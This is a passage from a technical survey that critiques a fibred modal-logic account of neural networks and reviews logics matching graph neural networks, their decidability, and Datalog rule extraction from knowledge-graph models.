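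El Harzli and colleagues also prove that their class of models qualifies as a fibred logic, by which they mean that compatible models exist and that renaming the worlds makes no difference. They show that the models exist by constructing one. The construction runs the fibred network on every possible n-bit input, collects the vectors that appear at each layer, and turns each vector into a world. A network with 11 input bits would need 2,048 runs, and one with 100 would need about 10³⁰.

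### From the tree to a formula

The formula starts from the root network alone. The root's characteristic formula, φ, lists every vector of 0s and 1s for which the root's output is above zero. In the example, the only such vector is (1, 1), so φ is p₁ ∧ p₂.

The tree then determines which boxes go in front of φ. If the root has one childless child, the formula is □φ, where □ is the child's box. If the root has two such children, the formula is □₁φ ∧ □₂φ. If the root's only child has a child of its own, the formula is □₁□₂φ. In general, El Harzli and colleagues write one box for each child of the root, put the formula for that child's subtree after it, and join these formulas with "and". They call the full formula ψ(φ, 𝓕), where 𝓕 is the tree. The φ at the end of every branch is the root's.

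Their Theorem 4.5 states the following. For every tree 𝓕 of the kind described above, and for every choice of weights for its root, there is a propositional formula φ such that:

- for every input x of n bits,
- for every collection of fibring functions that fits 𝓕, and
- for every fibred model compatible with the resulting network and x,

ψ(φ, 𝓕) is true at the root's world for x if and only if the network classifies x as true.

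In the example, the formula is □(p₁ ∧ p₂). To evaluate it on the input (0, 0):

1. The box belongs to the child, so we jump from the root's world for (0, 0) to the child's world for 0.
2. The child sends back (1, 1), so p₁ and p₂ are both true at this world.
3. The negating child outputs (1, 1) for 0 and (0, 0) for 1, so the world for 0 is related only to itself. Nothing else needs checking.
4. The formula is true, which agrees with the network.

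On the input (1, 0), the jump also leads to the child's world for 0. This time the child copies its input and returns (0, 0), so p₁ ∧ p₂ is false there. This makes the formula false, which matches the network's answer. The formula and the network also agree on the other two inputs.

### Checking the proof by hand

A small change to the example causes trouble. Suppose the fibring function passes both bits to the child and gives the first bit a weight of 0. The child's outputs and the network's four answers stay the same, but the child's Kripke model can now contain four worlds, some of which share an output. On the input (1, 1), the child copies the second bit, so it outputs (1, 1) for both the vector (1, 1) and the vector (0, 1). By C1, those two worlds are related, so □(p₁ ∧ p₂) is true only if p₁ and p₂ are true at both.

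C2 ensures that they are true at the world for (1, 1), where the jump lands. None of the conditions restricts which propositions are true at the world for (0, 1). If p₁ is false there, the model is still compatible, but the formula is false while the network's answer is true. The theorem covers every compatible model, so one such model contradicts it.

El Harzli and colleagues' own recipe produces a model with this problem. It sets the propositions at the child's world for (0, 1) by running the whole network on (0, 1). Since x₁ is 0 in that run, the fibring function selects the negating child, which returns (0, 0), so both propositions are false at that world. But the relation between the worlds comes from the copying child, which is the one used on (1, 1), so the recipe mixes two different networks in one Kripke model.

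The gap in the proof is at the step from a parent to its children. El Harzli and colleagues write that evaluating the boxed formulas "amounts to evaluating" what follows each box at the world where the jump lands, which overlooks the other worlds related to that world. They then argue that each of these subformulas is true exactly when the child returns the vector that the parent receives. But the child returns that vector whether the network's final answer is true or false, so the argument as worded cannot distinguish the two cases.

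Numbers other than 0 and 1 also cause a problem. If a child sends back (0.6, 0.6), the root computes 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2 and outputs "true". But φ lists only vectors of 0s and 1s, and p₁ has no obvious truth value when the first entry is 0.6. The consequence for the theorem depends on the child's position. At the root's first layer, C0 allows only worlds for vectors of 0s and 1s, so no compatible model exists. The theorem is then vacuously true, but the proof that such models always exist fails. At a later layer, the spliced vector belongs to a different Kripke model, which C0 does not cover. C2 then requires the same propositions to be true at two worlds without determining which propositions those are.

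One extra condition would repair the theorem for the example. The spliced vector must contain only 0s and 1s. At every world of the child's model, each proposition pᵢ must also be true exactly when the i-th entry of the vector spliced from the child's output at that world is 1. Since related worlds have the same output, they would then agree on every proposition. With this condition, □(p₁ ∧ p₂) matches the network on all four inputs, even when the child receives both bits. In deeper trees, the condition would have to track each output up to the root, because φ is always about the vector that the root receives.

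The first gap looks like an oversight in a definition, and the published version may already fix it. The restriction to 0s and 1s is more serious because El Harzli and colleagues apply the theorem to graph networks and transformers, whose activations can be any fraction between 0 and 1.

### One formula, opposite answers

Even with the extra condition, the formula contains very little information about what the network does. Suppose we swap the two settings of the child, so that it negates x₂ when x₁ = 1 and copies x₂ when x₁ = 0. The network then computes "x₁ differs from x₂", so its output changes for every input. The root and the tree are the same, so the formula is still □(p₁ ∧ p₂).

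This follows from the order of the theorem's clauses, which introduce the formula φ before the fibring functions, so the same φ must work for every collection of them. El Harzli and colleagues point out that their formulas depend only on the root network and the tree. This is useful to them because they want a formula for a graph network that stays the same when the data attached to the graph's nodes change.

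The formula □(p₁ ∧ p₂) fits every function of two bits. The fibring function receives both bits, so for each of the four inputs it can select a child that returns (1, 1) or one that returns (0, 0). That gives 2⁴ = 16 networks, one for each function, all with the same formula.

With more inputs, the formula gets longer without becoming more informative. Suppose that the root computes "at least 6 of 11" and one child overwrites all eleven entries. Then φ lists all 1,024 accepted inputs. The fibring function can still make the network compute any function of eleven bits by selecting children that return all 1s or all 0s, and □φ is the formula for all 2²⁰⁴⁸ of these functions.

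In the version where the child receives both bits, the Kripke models for "equals" and "differs" have the same worlds, related in the same way. The copying child and the negating child both group their four possible inputs by the second bit. The models differ only in which propositions are true at the child's worlds and where the jump for the spliced vector lands, both of which record the child's output.

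The extra condition also makes the boxes almost redundant. Related worlds agree on every proposition, so checking all of them gives the same result as checking the one where the jump lands. Replacing □ with ◇ in □(p₁ ∧ p₂) would not change its truth value on any input. If the root has several children with no children of their own, their conjuncts are either all true or all false, because C2 makes the propositions at each child's world match the same final vector. The formula therefore doesn't show which child was responsible for an answer.

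### Whether this is a theory of the network

A theory of a network should state what the network has learned. In plain propositional logic, the two example networks have different, very short theories. The first accepts an input when p₁ ↔ p₂ is true and the second when p₁ ↔ ¬p₂ is true, where ↔ means "if and only if". We can read both theories without running the networks. The fibred formula □(p₁ ∧ p₂) means only that both bits the child returns are 1. To find out when that happens, we need the compatible model, and we have to run the network to build it.

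A recipe that produced smaller models would not avoid this, because even the smallest compatible model for x has to include the child's weights on x, the child's input and the spliced vector. Anyone with the spliced vector can put it into the root's weighted sum and get the answer without using logic.

The worlds of a compatible model are activations, and C2 requires the weights of every child. It is therefore misleading for Sony AI (2026), which El Harzli and Besold list as an affiliation, to say that the framework lets researchers reason about a network as a logical theory "rather than inspecting internal activations or weights".

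d'Avila Garcez has also written about the general danger. d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, point out that it is trivial to represent any set of logical statements in a network if there are no rules about what counts as representing. Without a principled method, they write, "all neural networks represent all possible logical knowledge". They also warn that a proof of a one-to-one match between networks and logical theories does not necessarily tell us how to translate one into the other. Such a proof is useful, in their view, to the extent that people can find the translation in practice.

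They give an example of a match that does carry a network's content into formulas. A Hopfield network settles into stable states, which are the low points of a quantity called its energy. Penalty logic attaches a weight to each sentence, and a situation that violates the sentence incurs that weight as a penalty. The models of a set of sentences are the situations with the lowest total penalty. Every energy function of a Hopfield network can be written as a set of these weighted sentences, and every such set can be written as an energy function. If training changes the energy function, the sentences have to change too. Under El Harzli and colleagues' theorem, by contrast, training can change every child in the tree without changing the formula.

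El Harzli and colleagues present the correspondence as a foundation. They report no experiments and do not claim to have extracted a theory from a trained network. As a next step, they suggest looking for what the formulas for typical inputs have in common, as a way of "reverse-engineering the fibred logical theories learned by neural networks". They compare this to current interpretability research that breaks a network's computation into separate steps. They also hope that existing results on the complexity of modal and fibred logics will eventually help with verification, although they define their own logic only through its models and give no axioms or decision procedure for it.

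The theorem has some value as a first step, because it comes with a definition of when a Kripke model matches a fibred network. The compatible model also follows the order in which the network passes work from parent to child, which a formula that reproduces the network's answers need not do. But the suggested comparison of formulas is unlikely to recover what a network has learned. For a fixed root and tree, every input has the same formula, so there is nothing to compare. If the tree changes, the boxes change too, but they still contain no information about the children's weights. Researchers would have to compare the compatible models instead.

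The fibred language itself can express more than the theorem uses it for. In the network for "equals", this formula is true at the root's world for every input:

p₁ → (p₂ ↔ □(p₁ ∧ p₂))

It means that if the first bit is 1, the child sends back (1, 1) exactly when the second bit is 1. A companion formula, ¬p₁ → (¬p₂ ↔ □(p₁ ∧ p₂)), covers the inputs whose first bit is 0. Both are bridge principles because they connect facts about the root's input to facts about the child's output. In the network for "differs", each is false on the two inputs it applies to. Together they describe what the child does and when its behaviour changes, which □(p₁ ∧ p₂) alone does not.

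In an example this small, we can derive the first formula from the weights alone. When x₁ = 1, the fibring function gives the child two weights of 1 and no biases, so the child must copy x₂. A procedure that found such formulas for a trained network with thousands of inputs, without running the network on every combination of input values, would let us read a theory off the network. El Harzli and colleagues do not provide such a procedure.

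## Graph networks: a formula for each graph or one formula for all

The example networks in the last section always take two bits, but a graph neural network must accept inputs of any size, from a molecule with twelve atoms to a social network with a million users. El Harzli and colleagues use their correspondence theorem to derive a separate formula for every graph and every node in it. Other researchers have found logics in which one formula covers all graphs, which sometimes lets a program answer questions about every possible input at once.

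### One layer of a graph network

A graph consists of nodes and of edges that join pairs of nodes. Each node starts with a vector of 0s and 1s that records its labels, such as whether an atom is carbon. In each layer, every node u computes a new vector from its own vector and those of its neighbours v:

xᵤ′ = σ(B·xᵤ + Σᵥ A·xᵥ + b)

All nodes share the matrices A and B and the bias b, which are learned in training, so the same network runs on a graph of any size. The activation function σ is usually the truncated ReLU in this literature. It outputs 0 for a negative total, 1 for a total above 1, and otherwise the total itself.

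Suppose there is one label, p, and two layers. In the first, A = 1, B = 0 and b = −1, so a node gets the value 1 if at least two of its neighbours satisfy p, and 0 otherwise. The second layer adds up the neighbours' values, and the network accepts the node if the total is above 0. The network therefore accepts a node when some neighbour of it has at least two neighbours that satisfy p. On a path a–b–c where p is true at both ends, it computes the following:

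| Node | Label p | After layer 1 | Total in layer 2 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 | true |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0 | false |
| c | 1 | 0 | 1 | true |

### Unrolling the graph into a tree

Fibred networks form trees, and a graph is not usually a tree. El Harzli and colleagues get around this by picking one node and tracing its answer backwards. At each step the trace can move to a neighbour or stay where it is, because a layer also uses the node's own vector. Each such walk, up to the number of layers in length, becomes a node of the tree. For the answer at a, this works as follows:

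1. The root stands for a in layer 2. It needs the layer-1 values of a and b, so it has two children.
2. The child for a needs the labels of a and b. The child for b needs the labels of a, b and c. Together they have five children of their own.
3. These five pass on the labels. The child for a computes 0 − 1, which σ turns into 0, and the child for b computes 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.
4. The root adds up the values of a's neighbours. The only neighbour is b, so the total is 1 and the answer is true.

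Their Theorem 5.1 states that this is possible for every graph network, graph and node. Theorem 5.2 then applies the correspondence theorem to the tree, which gives a formula with one box for each node below the root. If φ is the root's characteristic formula, the formula for a is:

□₁(□₂φ ∧ □₃φ) ∧ □₄(□₅φ ∧ □₆φ ∧ □₇φ)

The formula for b has ten boxes because b has two neighbours. If we attach a fourth node to c, the formula has eleven boxes, even though the network is the same.

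The formula for a stays the same when the labels change because the labels are in the fibring functions. The fibred network's only official input is the label of a. The fibring functions supply the labels of b and c, so each labelling of the graph has its own collection of functions. They also supply the first layer's weights, so changing those weights doesn't change the formula either, as in the two-bit examples. For instance, if we change the layer to A = −1 and bias b = 2, a node gets 1 if fewer than two neighbours satisfy p, which reverses the answer at a for every labelling of the path.

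The definition of a compatible model doesn't quite fit this construction either. The root receives one block of numbers for the node itself and one for each neighbour, so the spliced vector is longer than the node's label vector, but condition C0 pairs the worlds at this layer with label vectors. If C0 is taken literally, no graph with edges has a compatible model, and Theorem 5.2 is only vacuously true. The natural repair is a proposition for every entry of the longer vector. In the example, φ for node a could then be the single proposition "the value from b is 1".

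Graph attention networks are a variant that gives neighbours unequal weight. Each layer scores a node's neighbours, and the node itself, using the vectors of the two nodes being compared. El Harzli and colleagues assume hard attention, so the highest-scoring nodes share all the weight equally. In the tree, an extra child at each step does the weighting. A transformer encoder, which reads a whole text at once, is an attention network on a graph that joins every word to every other, with each word's position added to its vector. For a text of 100 words and a network of two layers, the formula has 10,201 boxes. A text of 101 words needs a different formula, with 10,404 boxes.

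In these trees the root has children at two of its layers, but the correspondence theorem requires all of the root's children to be at the same layer. So even with the repair above, the proof would cover only graph networks without attention.

### Using the graph itself as the Kripke model

We can connect graph networks with modal logic more directly than the fibred account does, where worlds are activations. If we take the graph's nodes as worlds, its edges as the reachability relation and its labels as propositions, the input is already a Kripke model. ◇p is then true at a node when some neighbour satisfies p. Graded modal logic adds a counting version, ◇≥k A, which is true at a node when at least k of its neighbours satisfy A.

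In this logic, ◇◇≥2 p describes the example network at every node of every graph. In the altered network, the change to the first layer also changes the formula, to ◇¬◇≥2 p.

Barceló, Kostylev and colleagues (2020), in *The Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks*, proved that for every formula of graded modal logic, some graph network computes it. Their construction gives every subformula its own entry in the node vectors and computes the entries from the smallest subformula to the largest. They also proved a partial converse, that if a graph network computes a property definable in first-order logic (the logic of "every node" and "some node"), then graded modal logic can define it too. This holds whatever functions the layers use. The limit exists because information travels one edge per layer. A two-layer network, for example, cannot determine whether the graph contains an isolated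 node far away.

The first half of the result does depend on the activation function. According to *The logic of rational graph neural networks* (2023), no single network whose activations are quotients of polynomials can compute some quite simple formulas of graded modal logic on every graph.

### Comparing counts

Many graph networks compute properties that first-order logic cannot express. For example, a layer can give neighbours with label p a weight of 1 and neighbours with label q a weight of −1, so that its total is positive exactly when more neighbours have label p than label q. Nunn, Sälzer and colleagues (2024), in *A Logic for Reasoning about Aggregate-Combine Graph Neural Networks*, proved that first-order logic cannot express such comparisons, and so neither can graded modal logic. Their logic, K#, can express them because it has a term #A for the number of neighbours that satisfy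 A and allows linear inequalities between such terms. In K#, "more p than q" is written #p ≥ #q + 1.

Their running example is a network that should recommend users of a social network who have at least one musician friend and at most one-third of whose friends play the tuba:

(#musician ≥ 1) ∧ (#⊤ ≥ 3 × #tubaplayer)

Here ⊤ is always true, so #⊤ is the total number of friends. Nunn and colleagues proved that every K# formula has an equivalent graph network with summed neighbours, truncated ReLU and whole-number weights, and that every such network has an equivalent K# formula. Translating these networks into logic is efficient. When the labels are 0 or 1 and the weights are whole numbers, the truncated ReLU can only output 0 or 1, so each entry of each vector is the truth value of one inequality.

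Fractional weights make this harder because activations can then lie between 0 and 1. Benedikt, Lu and Tan (2024), in *Decidability of Graph Neural Networks via Logical Characterizations*, solved the problem by considering the set of vectors a layer can produce across all graphs, which they call the layer's spectrum. If all weights are fractions, the totals in the first layer are multiples of a single fraction, and only finitely many of those multiples lie between 0 and 1. The same argument applies to the next layer, with a smaller fraction. The spectrum is therefore finite, and one can write a formula for each vector in it.

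Suppose the first layer computes σ(½ × #p). Its spectrum is 0, ½ and 1, and the formulas for these values are #p = 0, #p = 1 and #p ≥ 2. If the network accepts a node when its neighbours' values add up to at least 2, its formula is:

#(#p = 1) + 2 × #(#p ≥ 2) ≥ 4

Benedikt and colleagues use a modal logic with Presburger quantifiers, which are named after an arithmetic of whole numbers that has addition but no multiplication of variables. This logic matches graph networks with any activation function that is constant below some input and above another. The weights have to be rational numbers, though. Benedikt and colleagues show that a layer with the weights √2 and −1 already has infinitely many possible outputs.

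Such a formula can be too long to help a reader understand what the network has learned. A computer using 32 bits stores 0.1 as 13,421,773/134,217,728. For a first-layer entry with this weight, the method lists 134,217,729 candidate values, and each needs its own formula. Rounding the weights would shorten the formula, but it would then describe a different network.

### Simpler networks and simpler logics

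Unlimited counting takes these networks beyond first-order logic. Cuenca Grau, Feng and Wałęga (2025), in *The Correspondence Between Bounded Graph Neural Networks and Fragments of First-Order Logic*, study networks that count neighbours with the same vector only up to some number k. Their results are exact in both directions, from network to formula and from formula to network, and they don't require the assumption that the property is first-order definable.

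| What each layer can use | Matching logic | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Which vectors occur among neighbours | Modal logic | Some neighbour satisfies p |
| Counts among neighbours, up to k | Graded modal logic | At least two neighbours satisfy p |
| The same, plus counts over the whole graph, up to k | Graded modal logic with global counting | At least two nodes anywhere satisfy p |
| Counts among neighbours and among non-neighbours, up to k | C² | At least two non-neighbours satisfy p |

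C² is first-order logic with "at least k" quantifiers but only two variables, which a formula can reuse. Networks that take the maximum over neighbours, a common design, belong in the first row. The formulas use familiar logics but are not necessarily short. With one label and k = 2, Cuenca Grau and colleagues' bound allows 18 different vectors after one layer and about 7 billion after two.

Networks that average over neighbours count in yet another way. *Logical Characterizations of GNNs with Mean Aggregation* (2025) introduces ratio modal logic for them, in which a formula can require that a certain share of the neighbours satisfy p. The paper also gives a clear case where uniform and non-uniform results differ. If we may write a new formula for each graph size, graded modal logic can express everything that ratio modal logic can. "More than half of the neighbours satisfy p", for example,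 is equivalent to the following formula in graphs of up to four nodes:

◇≥2 p ∨ (◇p ∧ ¬◇≥2 ⊤)

The formula fails in a graph of five nodes, where a node can have four neighbours and two are no longer a majority. No single formula of graded modal logic works for graphs of all sizes.

### Checking every graph at once

A network with a uniform formula ψ accepts some node of some graph exactly when ψ is satisfiable, meaning true somewhere in some finite model. To check whether the network could recommend a user when more than a third of their friends play the tuba, we ask whether ψ ∧ ¬(#⊤ ≥ 3 × #tubaplayer) is satisfiable. If it isn't, the network is safe in this respect on graphs of every size, which we could not establish by testing it on individual graphs. Two networks are equivalent if no node satisfies one network's formula but not the other's. We cannot answer such questions with the fibred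 formulas, since each is about a single graph and its truth depends on a model that already contains the labels.

Whether a program can always answer these questions depends on the activation function and on which vectors the layers sum. In networks with a global readout, the layers sum the vectors of all nodes in the graph as well as those of each node's neighbours.

| Activation | Neighbours only | With global readout |
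|---|---|---|
| Truncated ReLU | Decidable, PSPACE-complete | Undecidable if a layer can mix the two sums; decidable if none does |
| ReLU | Undecidable, but NEXP-complete if the sums follow edges in one direction only | Undecidable |

These results are in the 2024 paper by Benedikt and colleagues, except for the case of unmixed sums, which came later. Nunn and colleagues independently found the PSPACE result for whole-number weights.

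The decidable case involves infinitely many graphs, but if a network has L layers and no readout, its output at a node depends only on what lies within L edges of that node. Benedikt and colleagues can therefore unroll any accepted graph into a tree of depth L, much as in the fibring construction, without changing the answer at the root. They then treat the number of children of each type as an unknown in a system of linear inequalities. By a known theorem, if such a system has a whole-number solution, it has one below a certain size, so they only need to search trees up to that size. The trees can still be exponentially large, but the program can explore them one branch at a time, so the memory it needs grows only polynomially with the size of the network, although the running time may grow much faster. The problem is PSPACE-complete in general and NP-complete when the number of layers is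 fixed, like ordinary propositional satisfiability.

A global readout can make the problem undecidable because it lets a network multiply. Suppose every node in a set X has as many edges into a set Z as there are nodes in a set Y, and every node in Z has exactly one edge from X. Then Z has |X| × |Y| nodes. To check the first condition, a network must compare the number of a node's neighbours with a count over the whole graph, which the readout provides. Addition and multiplication are enough to encode the problem of whether equations have whole-number solutions, which no algorithm can solve in general and which also makes some fusions of modal logics undecidable.

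In practice, a readout usually comes only at the end. *Deciding two-variable logic with global and local Presburger quantification* (Benedikt, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that satisfiability is decidable for truncated-ReLU networks in which each layer uses either neighbours or the whole graph, not both. It does not yet give a tight bound on the computational complexity. When all sums follow outgoing edges only, satisfiability is decidable even with mixed layers, a case the 2024 paper had left open.

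The restriction in the second row of the table is more serious because ordinary ReLU is so widely used. Its outputs have no upper limit, so the spectrum is no longer finite. But these impossibility results assume exact arithmetic. According to the 2026 paper, verification is decidable for quantised graph networks, in which every operation works on a finite set of numbers.

### Which logic matches a global readout?

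Barceló and colleagues proved that graph networks with a readout can compute every property in C², then trained networks with and without one to see whether it made a difference in practice. On artificial graphs labelled according to C² formulas, networks without a readout struggled to fit even the training data, while those with a readout worked even on graphs larger than any in training. In these experiments, the training results matched what the networks' expressive power would predict.

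For several years it was unclear whether such networks could compute any first-order properties beyond C². *Aggregate-Combine-Readout GNNs Are More Expressive Than Logic C2* (Hauke and Wałęga, 2025) showed that they can, using functions designed for the purpose. *Towards Understanding the Expressive Power of GNNs with Global Readout (Extended Summary)* (Funk and Kojelis), presented at a workshop in July 2026, showed that plain sums are enough.

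Their example is a strict ranking, a graph with an edge from each node to every node ranked below it. A ranking of n nodes has n(n−1)/2 edges and n(n−1)(n−2)/6 two-step paths, and any other graph with the same numbers of nodes and edges has more two-step paths. With three nodes, a ranking has three edges and one two-step path, while a cycle has the same number of edges but three two-step paths. A network can recognise rankings by using sums to compute both counts, but no C² formula defines the class of rankings.

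Funk and Kojelis also identify two cases in which the first-order properties that these networks can compute are exactly those expressible in graded modal logic with global counting. In the first, no node has more than some fixed number of neighbours, as in molecules or road networks. In the second, the network counts neighbours only up to a fixed number k, even if its readout has no such limit. The logic for the general case is still unknown.

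Recurrent graph networks, which apply their layers repeatedly, are much more powerful than those that apply them a fixed number of times. In an invited talk at the same workshop, LogicNN (2026), Martin Grohe presented joint work with Eran Rosenbluth showing that recurrent networks can emulate every graph algorithm that treats nodes alike when message passing cannot tell them apart. If the nodes start with random values, these networks can emulate all graph algorithms. This power is useful to people designing such networks, but it makes it less likely that a logic simple enough to reason with will describe them all.

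### From many fibred formulas to one

El Harzli and colleagues want to merge their separate formulas into a uniform one. They already know that a single Presburger formula exists for graph networks with truncated ReLU, so the problem is how to derive it from the fibred formulas. They propose to start from the vectors that their recipe for compatible models collects at each layer, which are closely related to the spectrum. They hope that common features of the fibred formulas, together with the finiteness of the spectrum, will lead to the Presburger formula, and that the same method will then work for attention networks and transformer encoders, for which no exact uniform logic is known. They leave the details to future work.

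The path example suggests what the merging would involve. The child for b has three children of its own, and the fibred formula gives each a separate box. The Presburger formula instead groups neighbours by the vector they hold and counts each group, so it still works when b gains a neighbour. The coefficients in its inequalities come from the weights of every layer. Since the fibred formulas contain only the last layer's weights, the rest would have to come from the fibring functions or the compatible models.

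Attention creates a further obstacle because it can make the spectrum infinite. If all the scores in an attention layer are equal, hard attention averages over all the words in the text. When the value is 1 for words that satisfy p and 0 for the others, the result is the share of words that satisfy p. Over texts of every length, this share can be any fraction between 0 and 1, and the truncated ReLU leaves these fractions unchanged. A single inequality can still test whether the share is at least one-half. But if a second layer adds up such shares from different nodes of a graph, the method of writing one formula for each possible value would need infinitely many formulas.

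## Rules extracted from graph networks trained on knowledge graphs

Researchers have used knowledge graphs to study what trained graph networks have learned, as opposed to what they could compute, because many regularities in these graphs are easy to write as if-then rules. For some specially restricted networks, they can extract a finite set of rules that makes exactly the same predictions. They have also proved that no rule of this type holds on every dataset for a popular unrestricted network.

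### Facts and rules

A knowledge graph is a set of facts about named things. Some facts give a thing a type, such as company(Acme), and others link two things, such as works_for(Ana, Acme). Most knowledge graphs have gaps, so engineers train networks to predict the missing facts from the known ones.

Datalog is a language of if-then rules that derive new facts from old ones. One Datalog rule is:

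works_for(x, y) ∧ based_in(y, z) → lives_in(x, z)

If the graph contains works_for(Ana, Acme) and based_in(Acme, Oslo), the rule derives lives_in(Ana, Oslo). Basic Datalog has no "not", so adding facts never cancels a conclusion. If we add a second employer based in Lima, the rule still derives lives_in(Ana, Oslo), along with lives_in(Ana, Lima).

A rule is sound for a network if, on any dataset, the network predicts everything that the rule derives. A set of rules is equivalent to the network if, on any dataset, applying the rules once produces the same facts as running the network once, although Datalog programs usually apply their rules repeatedly.

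### Networks that never withdraw a prediction

Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable GNN-Based Models over Knowledge Graphs*, designed a graph network that behaves like Datalog. It has a node for each thing and for each pair of things that already appear together in a fact. To predict a new relation between Ana and Acme, it adds a label to the node for that pair. The design imposes three restrictions:

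- No weight is negative, although biases can be.
- Each node takes the largest value among its neighbours, entry by entry, instead of the sum.
- The activation function and the final threshold never turn a larger input into a smaller output.

Adding a fact to the graph cannot lower the network's inputs. Since no weight is negative, it cannot lower the values in the first layer or any later layer either, so every existing prediction remains. Two variables in a rule may also refer to the same thing. Taking the maximum over neighbours handles this case, because merging two neighbours into one cannot lower a maximum, though it could lower a sum.

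One run of such a network can therefore prove that a rule is sound on every dataset. To test the rule led(x, y) → played_for(x, y), we invent two names, a and b, and give the network the single fact led(a, b). If the network predicts played_for(a, b), the rule is sound. This is because every dataset to which the rule applies contains led(a, b) with its own names in place of a and b, and adding more facts cannot remove the prediction.

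Tena Cucala and colleagues also proved that a finite set of rules is enough to match the whole network. For each entry of a node's vector, only one neighbour of each kind matters in each layer, the one with the largest value. This limits how many variables a rule needs, but a rule about a relation between two things could still have up to 3,722 of them for a network with two layers and vectors of length 10.

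### The extraction procedure

The procedure searches for rules in order of length, up to a chosen number of conditions:

1. List every combination of conditions of the current length, and keep those with the tree-like shape that the theorem requires.
2. Replace each variable with an invented name, which turns the conditions into a small dataset.
3. Run the network on this dataset.
4. For each fact that the network predicts, record a rule from the conditions to that fact.
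5. Discard the rule if one already recorded implies it.

Like TREPAN, the procedure only queries the network. TREPAN's rules only approximate the network it queries, but the restrictions on this network mean that each answer proves something about infinitely many datasets. The extracted rules are therefore guaranteed to make the same predictions as the network, though the network may compute them by different steps.

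Tena Cucala and colleagues trained two-layer networks on twelve benchmarks, four from each of three collections. They compared the networks with DRUM, which learns chains of conditions by training a model, and AnyBURL, which mines rules directly from the data. Half of the test facts were false, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Collection | Accuracy of restricted network | DRUM | AnyBURL | Extracted rules with one or two conditions |
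|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15K-237 | 66–71% | 66–70% | 63–74% | 31,270–90,467 |
| NELL-995 | 74–89% | 59–69% | 72–88% | 364–7,393 |
| WN18RR | 64–81% | 77–86% | 74–88% | 22–74 |

These short rules recovered nearly all of the networks' correct predictions, losing an average of 1.6% of recall (the share of true facts found). Some are sensible, such as "if x is y's sibling, then y is x's sibling" and "if x led team y, then x played for y". A person could check all 22 rules from the smallest set in a few minutes. A set of 90,467 rules is too long for a person to read, but a program could search it for rules that should not be there.

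This network cannot express the rule about where Ana lives. If no fact links Ana and Oslo, the pair has no node, so the network cannot predict a relation between them. Even if the graph contains visited(Ana, Oslo), the network cannot check that the company Ana works for is the one based in Oslo. In an extracted rule for a relation between x and z, conditions on x's other connections cannot share a variable with conditions on z's other connections.

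This restriction excludes most of what AnyBURL finds. On the first FB15K-237 benchmark, AnyBURL produced 2,812 rules, of which 252 had the required shape and 72 were sound for the network. On the benchmark's test graph, the network predicted everything derived by 1,371 of the 2,812 rules, so a rule can hold for a network's predictions on a particular dataset without being sound for the network.

Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues (2023), in *On the Correspondence Between Monotonic Max-Sum GNNs and Datalog*, extended the equivalence to networks in which each node adds up its neighbours' values. A sum can grow without limit, but a rule mentions a fixed number of things, so the proof finds a number of neighbours for each layer beyond which extra ones make no difference. For example, if each neighbour with label p adds 0.25 to a total that must reach 1, a rule that requires four different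 such neighbours covers every case. The proof relies on the weights being non-negative, because a network that compares two counts, as in "more p than q", has no such limit. The paper shows that a program can compute the rules in principle, but leaves a practical method to later work.

### The standard network had no sound rules

Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024), in *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, studied R-GCN, a common network for knowledge graphs, without the restrictions. The version they studied sums neighbours' values and allows negative weights.

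A simplified network shows how a negative weight can break a rule. Suppose it predicts q at a node when this total is at least 1:

2 × p − 0.1 × #r

Here p is 1 if the node has label p and 0 otherwise, and #r is the number of neighbours with label r. The rule p(x) → q(x) holds for nodes with up to ten such neighbours. With eleven, the total is 0.9 and the network no longer predicts q(x), so the rule is unsound.

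Morris and colleagues turned this into a general test. For each type of fact that a network can predict, they look for a pattern of extra facts that lowers the relevant total further with each added copy. If they find one, no Datalog rule with that type of conclusion can be sound, because they can take the smallest dataset that satisfies the rule's conditions and attach copies of the pattern until the network no longer predicts the conclusion. One such pattern is enough, so they tried 1,000 random patterns per network instead of all of them.

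The researchers trained R-GCN ten times on each of eleven datasets. In every case, the test showed that the model had no sound rules for any type of fact. The researchers had planted simple rules in six of the datasets by adding the rules' consequences to the data, which should have made these datasets easy. On one of them, where most of the correct answers followed from rules of the form R(x, y) → S(x, y), R-GCN reached 99.66% accuracy but had no sound rules.

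Morris and colleagues conclude that high accuracy is a poor guide to whether a network has learned the rules behind its data. That is fair, but soundness is a very strict standard. The proof places no limit on the number of extra facts, so a counterexample might need a node with thousands of neighbours when no node in the data has more than fifty. The network could follow the planted rule on every realistic graph and still fail the test. They list a more relaxed definition of soundness as future work. Counting the extra facts needed to break each rule would already help separate rules that fail on realistic graphs from those that fail only on unrealistic ones.

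The result also covers only rules without "not". In the simplified network, "p, and at most ten neighbours with label r" does guarantee q. Datalog cannot express "at most ten", but the counting logics for graph networks can, so R-GCN may have a logical theory, though not one in Datalog.

### Training networks to have sound rules

Morris and colleagues tried two changes to training. One sets every negative weight to zero after each training step, which makes the network monotonic, meaning that new facts never remove a prediction. The other sets only the weights smallest in absolute value to zero, until more than a chosen share of the outputs are monotonic. The results below are for a dataset planted with simple rules and with rules that have an exception, such as "R(x, y) implies T(x, y) unless y has an S-link to something".

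| Training | Accuracy | Outputs with provably no sound rules | Planted simple rules that are sound | Sound rules with one or two conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.0% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| More than 0% of outputs monotonic | 79.5% | 91% | 0% | 518 |
| More than 25% | 71.1% | 73% | 8% | 957 |
| More than 50% | 69.6% | 45% | 30% | 3,625 |
| No negative weights | 66.9% | 0% | 52% | 3,073 |

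Making the network fully monotonic lowered accuracy by 22 percentage points, because a monotonic network cannot learn exceptions. On the three standard benchmarks, which had no planted rules, removing negative weights instead raised accuracy, in one case from 60.4% to 91.9%. That increase probably overstates the benefit because, as Morris and colleagues explain, the validation data gave them little basis for choosing the threshold above which a prediction counts as "yes".

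Even a monotonic network can fail to learn some of the rules behind its data. On one dataset with planted rules, such a network was 99.67% accurate, but only 52% of the planted rules were sound for it.

### Scores and averages

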